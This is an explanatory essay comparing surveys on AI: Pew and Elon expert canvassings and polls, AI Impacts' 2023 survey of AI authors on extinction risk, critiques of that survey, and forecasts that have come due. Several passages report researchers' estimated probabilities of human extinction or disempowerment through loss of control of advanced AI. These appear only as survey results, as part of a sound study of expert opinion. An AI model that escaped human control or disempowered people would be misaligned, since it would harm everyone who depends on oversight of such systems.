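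Teachers also use the canvassing. Saylor Academy's *Survey X*, a reading for an online course, presents the 2018 results as a "trends survey" and asks students whether they feel fearful or hopeful after reading them. That seems a good use of the material, since the point is to get students arguing with the experts, which hardly requires a random sample.

*Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* (2023), from the political group America's New Majority Project, used Pew's 52% figure to make a political case, arguing that AI policies addressing privacy and other concerns "could draw bipartisan support". The inference is a bit hasty, because people can share a worry and still disagree about the remedy. Courthouse News used the figure more loosely that year. After describing Congress's interest in AI, its use by students and lawyers, and the Hollywood writers' strike, its reporter cited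 the poll as a sign that these issues were "resonating with Americans". Pew staff also present the trend to people who work on policy. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, hosts slides by Pew's Monica Anderson (2024), a different researcher from Janna Anderson, that include the figures from 2021 to 2023.

None of these examples includes evidence that a legislator, regulator or company changed a decision because of a canvassing or a poll. A policy that resembles the experts' recommendations would not be enough to show influence, because others may have proposed the same thing earlier. In 2026 Anderson and Rainie's experts urged governments to require independent safety audits before companies release AI systems, but Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution had already asked Congress for independent audits of automated decisions in September 2025, more than six months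 before the report came out.

*Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), the transcript of a House subcommittee hearing on the future of AI, contains no mention of Pew, Elon University or Rainie, who had been questioning experts on the subject for over a decade. Representative Shontel Brown said that workers in her Cleveland district were worried about their jobs, a claim that a public poll could have supported with national numbers. She then cited the consulting firm McKinsey on which workers face the greatest risk. The economist Samuel Hammond relied on measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete and on a forecast by a co-founder of Anthropic. One hearing is little evidence about Congress as a whole, and other committees may well cite Pew.

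The hearing shows that people can carelessly misstate a forecast even when the forecaster is in the room. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked Hammond about Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity", when AI starts building its own successors, could come as early as 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and said he expected something like it this decade. A few minutes later, Representative John McGuire attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond, then asked the other two witnesses for their dates.

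Credit for the studies' influence is shared, and some of it isn't Rainie's at all. In 2018 The Hill, Fortune and Digital Watch credited a report to Pew without naming Rainie or Janna Anderson. Scholars cite the same report as "Anderson et al.", which also leaves out his name. Rainie and Anderson deserve joint credit for the canvassings, and Rainie and Jason Husser for the election poll. Credit for the 52% figure belongs to Pew, which first got that result in a poll that began on July 31, 2023, around the time Rainie left for Elon.

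## What surveys of AI researchers add, and what each study shows about AI risk

In the canvassings and polls described so far, Rainie and his colleagues never asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Journalists who want an estimate often take it from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

### How AI Impacts surveys AI authors

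For their October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in one journal. They emailed the 20,066 people whose addresses they found, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

Grace and colleagues' invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. They also paid respondents $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They had first tested payment on a tenth of the list by offering money to half of that group, and many more people in that half responded.

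Because the survey team started from a list, they could also check who hadn't responded. They looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. This could have skewed the results if highly cited researchers saw less danger, but those who responded answered questions about extremely bad outcomes much like everyone else.

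Grace and colleagues gave different versions of some questions to random groups of researchers, a test that Elon University's poll on human purpose lacked. The three questions about extinction went to separate groups, while nearly everyone answered a fourth about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording and the averages.

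| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

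The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median, in the second row, is 10% rather than 5%. The difference probably reflects the wording more than any belief about control.

The wording had a far greater effect on dates. Some AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

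Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two groups' answers differ. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the second had just thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. In their earlier preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may imagine employers adopting the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. A reporter could truthfully write that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in about 25 years, or that they expect it in about 90.

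AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, and they do not appear to be out yet.

### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

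The point about assumptions is fair for the last row of the table, but the three extinction questions contain no such assumption, and their medians are just as high. His doubt about the quality of the answers is harder to dismiss, and Grace hardly disputes it. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey by arguing that people used to say nobody in AI worried about extinction, and the results show that this is false. She also argues that policymakers are guessing about the future whether or not they admit it, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than unstated ones. He and Grace disagree more about whether collecting the forecasts is useful than about how accurate they are.

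Dietterich's refusal raises a separate problem, which is that the results will be too gloomy if researchers who find the questions silly don't respond. Grace points out that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried people being more likely to take the survey, but we still don't know how the researchers who refused would have answered.

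Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had skipped the survey because of their opinions. Suppose that figure is right, that all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. Then 53% of invited authors would put the chance at 5% or more, instead of the 58% in the survey, and the median would still be 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if such refusers made up about one in six of the non-respondents. That result is therefore fairly robust, though nobody has a good count of the people who refused for Dietterich's reasons.

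Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

### Pew's 2024 survey of AI experts

Pew included those conferences when it surveyed AI experts itself in 2024, about a year after Rainie left. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, its researchers listed the authors and speakers at 21 conferences, from the big technical ones to meetings on ethics, government and finance. They emailed 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States, and 1,013 (about 13%) took part.

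Pew's first invitations drew very few responses. Pew then rewrote them to stress the topic and, after a trial, offered $25. AI Impacts, by contrast, had kept its topic vague. Pew's approach may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI, positive or negative.

Pew did not weight the answers and says they represent only the people who responded. It reports a margin of error of 3.1 points, but that figure is unreliable because Pew drew no random sample.

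Pew put its concerned–excited question to these experts and to the public, which makes it possible to set three groups side by side.

| Group | When they answered | What they reacted to | More excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassed experts (Pew and Elon) | December 2022 – February 2023 | Changes in digital technology by 2035 | 18% | 37% |
| AI experts (Pew) | August – October 2024 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 47% | 15% |
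| US adults (Pew) | August 2024 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 11% | 51% |

The first two groups of experts were different people who answered different questions, so the gap between their answers doesn't show that experts became far more positive in less than two years. Pew Research Center and Elon also asked the canvassed experts to describe the "most harmful or menacing" changes ahead right before asking how they felt, which probably didn't make their answers more positive. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

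The second and third rows are a better comparison because the question was the same and the dates were close. People who work on AI seem to be more enthusiastic about it than the public, at least among those who answer surveys. They may know something the public doesn't. It's also possible that enthusiasts choose careers in AI, or that the experts expect to benefit from it. Pew Research Center found that 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

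The overall result also depends on the mix of experts surveyed. Among the men, 53% were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% among the women. The overall figure of 47% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With an even split, it would have been about 42%, still almost four times the public's 11%.

The two groups were close on other questions. Among the experts, 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, as were 66% of the public. Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

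People can also be excited about AI in daily life and still fear a disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Mood and estimated risk can even move in opposite directions. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the American public became much more concerned over roughly the same period.

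### A Harvard audience answers the extinction question

A poll at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 shows how much self-selection can change a survey's result. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. The audience was asked a version of the first AI Impacts extinction question before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who answered both times. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60% range beforehand, about ten times the AI authors' 5%, and in the 60 to 80% range afterward.

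Self-selection is probably the main reason for the high starting point, since people who expect AI to go well have less reason to spend an evening on such a book. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. Five of the seven began at 20% or higher, which may have made a low answer look extreme. The audience also answered more than two years after the AI authors did, and AI had progressed a great deal in that time.

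Another item in the same poll avoids the wording problem. Kestin and Soares asked, in wording other pollsters had used, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's answers don't represent opinion at Harvard or in the country as a whole, though the audience may be right about AI.

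### Asking for a probability and asking for the main worry

The AI Impacts figures seem to conflict with a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Karanam answered the title's question by concluding that the survey "suggests not".

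A researcher whose main worry is false information may still take the risk of extinction seriously. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and is certain that it will flood the next election with fakes, might name the fakes as their main worry because they are near and sure to come. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of AI researchers said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven scenarios, and 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

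The 3% also depends on how Karanam grouped the answers. Alignment and control had its own category, with 4%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to as much as 12%, slightly more than malicious use, though some answers may appear in more than one category. Still, the survey shows that few researchers bring up extinction unprompted, which AI Impacts can't show.

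Elon's 2026 canvassing was also open-ended. Janna Anderson told The Center Square that the central risk the experts described "is not a single catastrophic AI event". Nobody had asked them for the probability of a catastrophe, so her remark doesn't show that they think one is unlikely. They expected AI to quietly take over decisions, which might even count as the "permanent and severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts questions if it went far enough. Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that she can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for outcomes of this kind.

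### Two forecasts that have come due

Forecasters can be judged once the date of their forecast has passed. In their 2014 canvassing, *AI, Robotics and the Future of Jobs*, Pew and Elon asked experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the experts, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

US employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in mid-2014 and just under 160 million in 2025. The increase is consistent with the 52%'s view but doesn't confirm it, because the population also grew and total employment doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes. AI could have destroyed more jobs than it created while hospitals and restaurants hired enough people to offset the loss. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence of how well the experts forecast as a group, because they split almost evenly and about half would be right either way.

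In a preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that published AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a 50% chance that by 2050 an AI system could answer one of a list of famous open questions in mathematics "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked it by computer the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

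The Riemann proof doesn't quite fit the wording of the forecast, because Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But the AI authors defined "feasible" generously, counting any task that one of the best-resourced labs could manage within a year of deciding to try. Two Millennium problems have been solved in three months, so the forecast date of 2050 looks much too late.

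This is only one forecast out of 39, and it is easy to pick out afterward because it is so striking. A fair test would score every task, including the less striking ones. A 50% chance by 2050 also leaves some chance of success by 2026. If AI authors had given each of the 39 tasks a 5% chance of arriving that early, about two such surprises would be normal. Their forecasts have not always been too cautious, either. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, later respondents gave a later expected date for 15.

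It would also test forecasts about what AI can do. Being wrong about the date of a proof doesn't show that the 5% estimate for extinction is too low or too high. That estimate is nearly impossible to score, because someone who said 5% and someone who said 0.1% would both expect the world to survive.

### Which study supports which claim

Pew's polls are the best evidence here of the American public's mood, because they use random recruitment and have repeated a question for years. The canvassings and the University College London survey are better for learning what kinds of harm informed people have thought of, including harms that no pollster would have listed. The AI Impacts survey is the strongest of these studies for the probabilities that AI researchers give when asked, as long as people who cite it say which question they are quoting.

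None of these studies measures the actual risk. Other groups' estimates don't agree with one another either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. College graduates in the same project gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but treating the 5% figure as a measurement would be unwise. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. Grace defends the survey, but she also says the numbers are mostly a reason to do such research.
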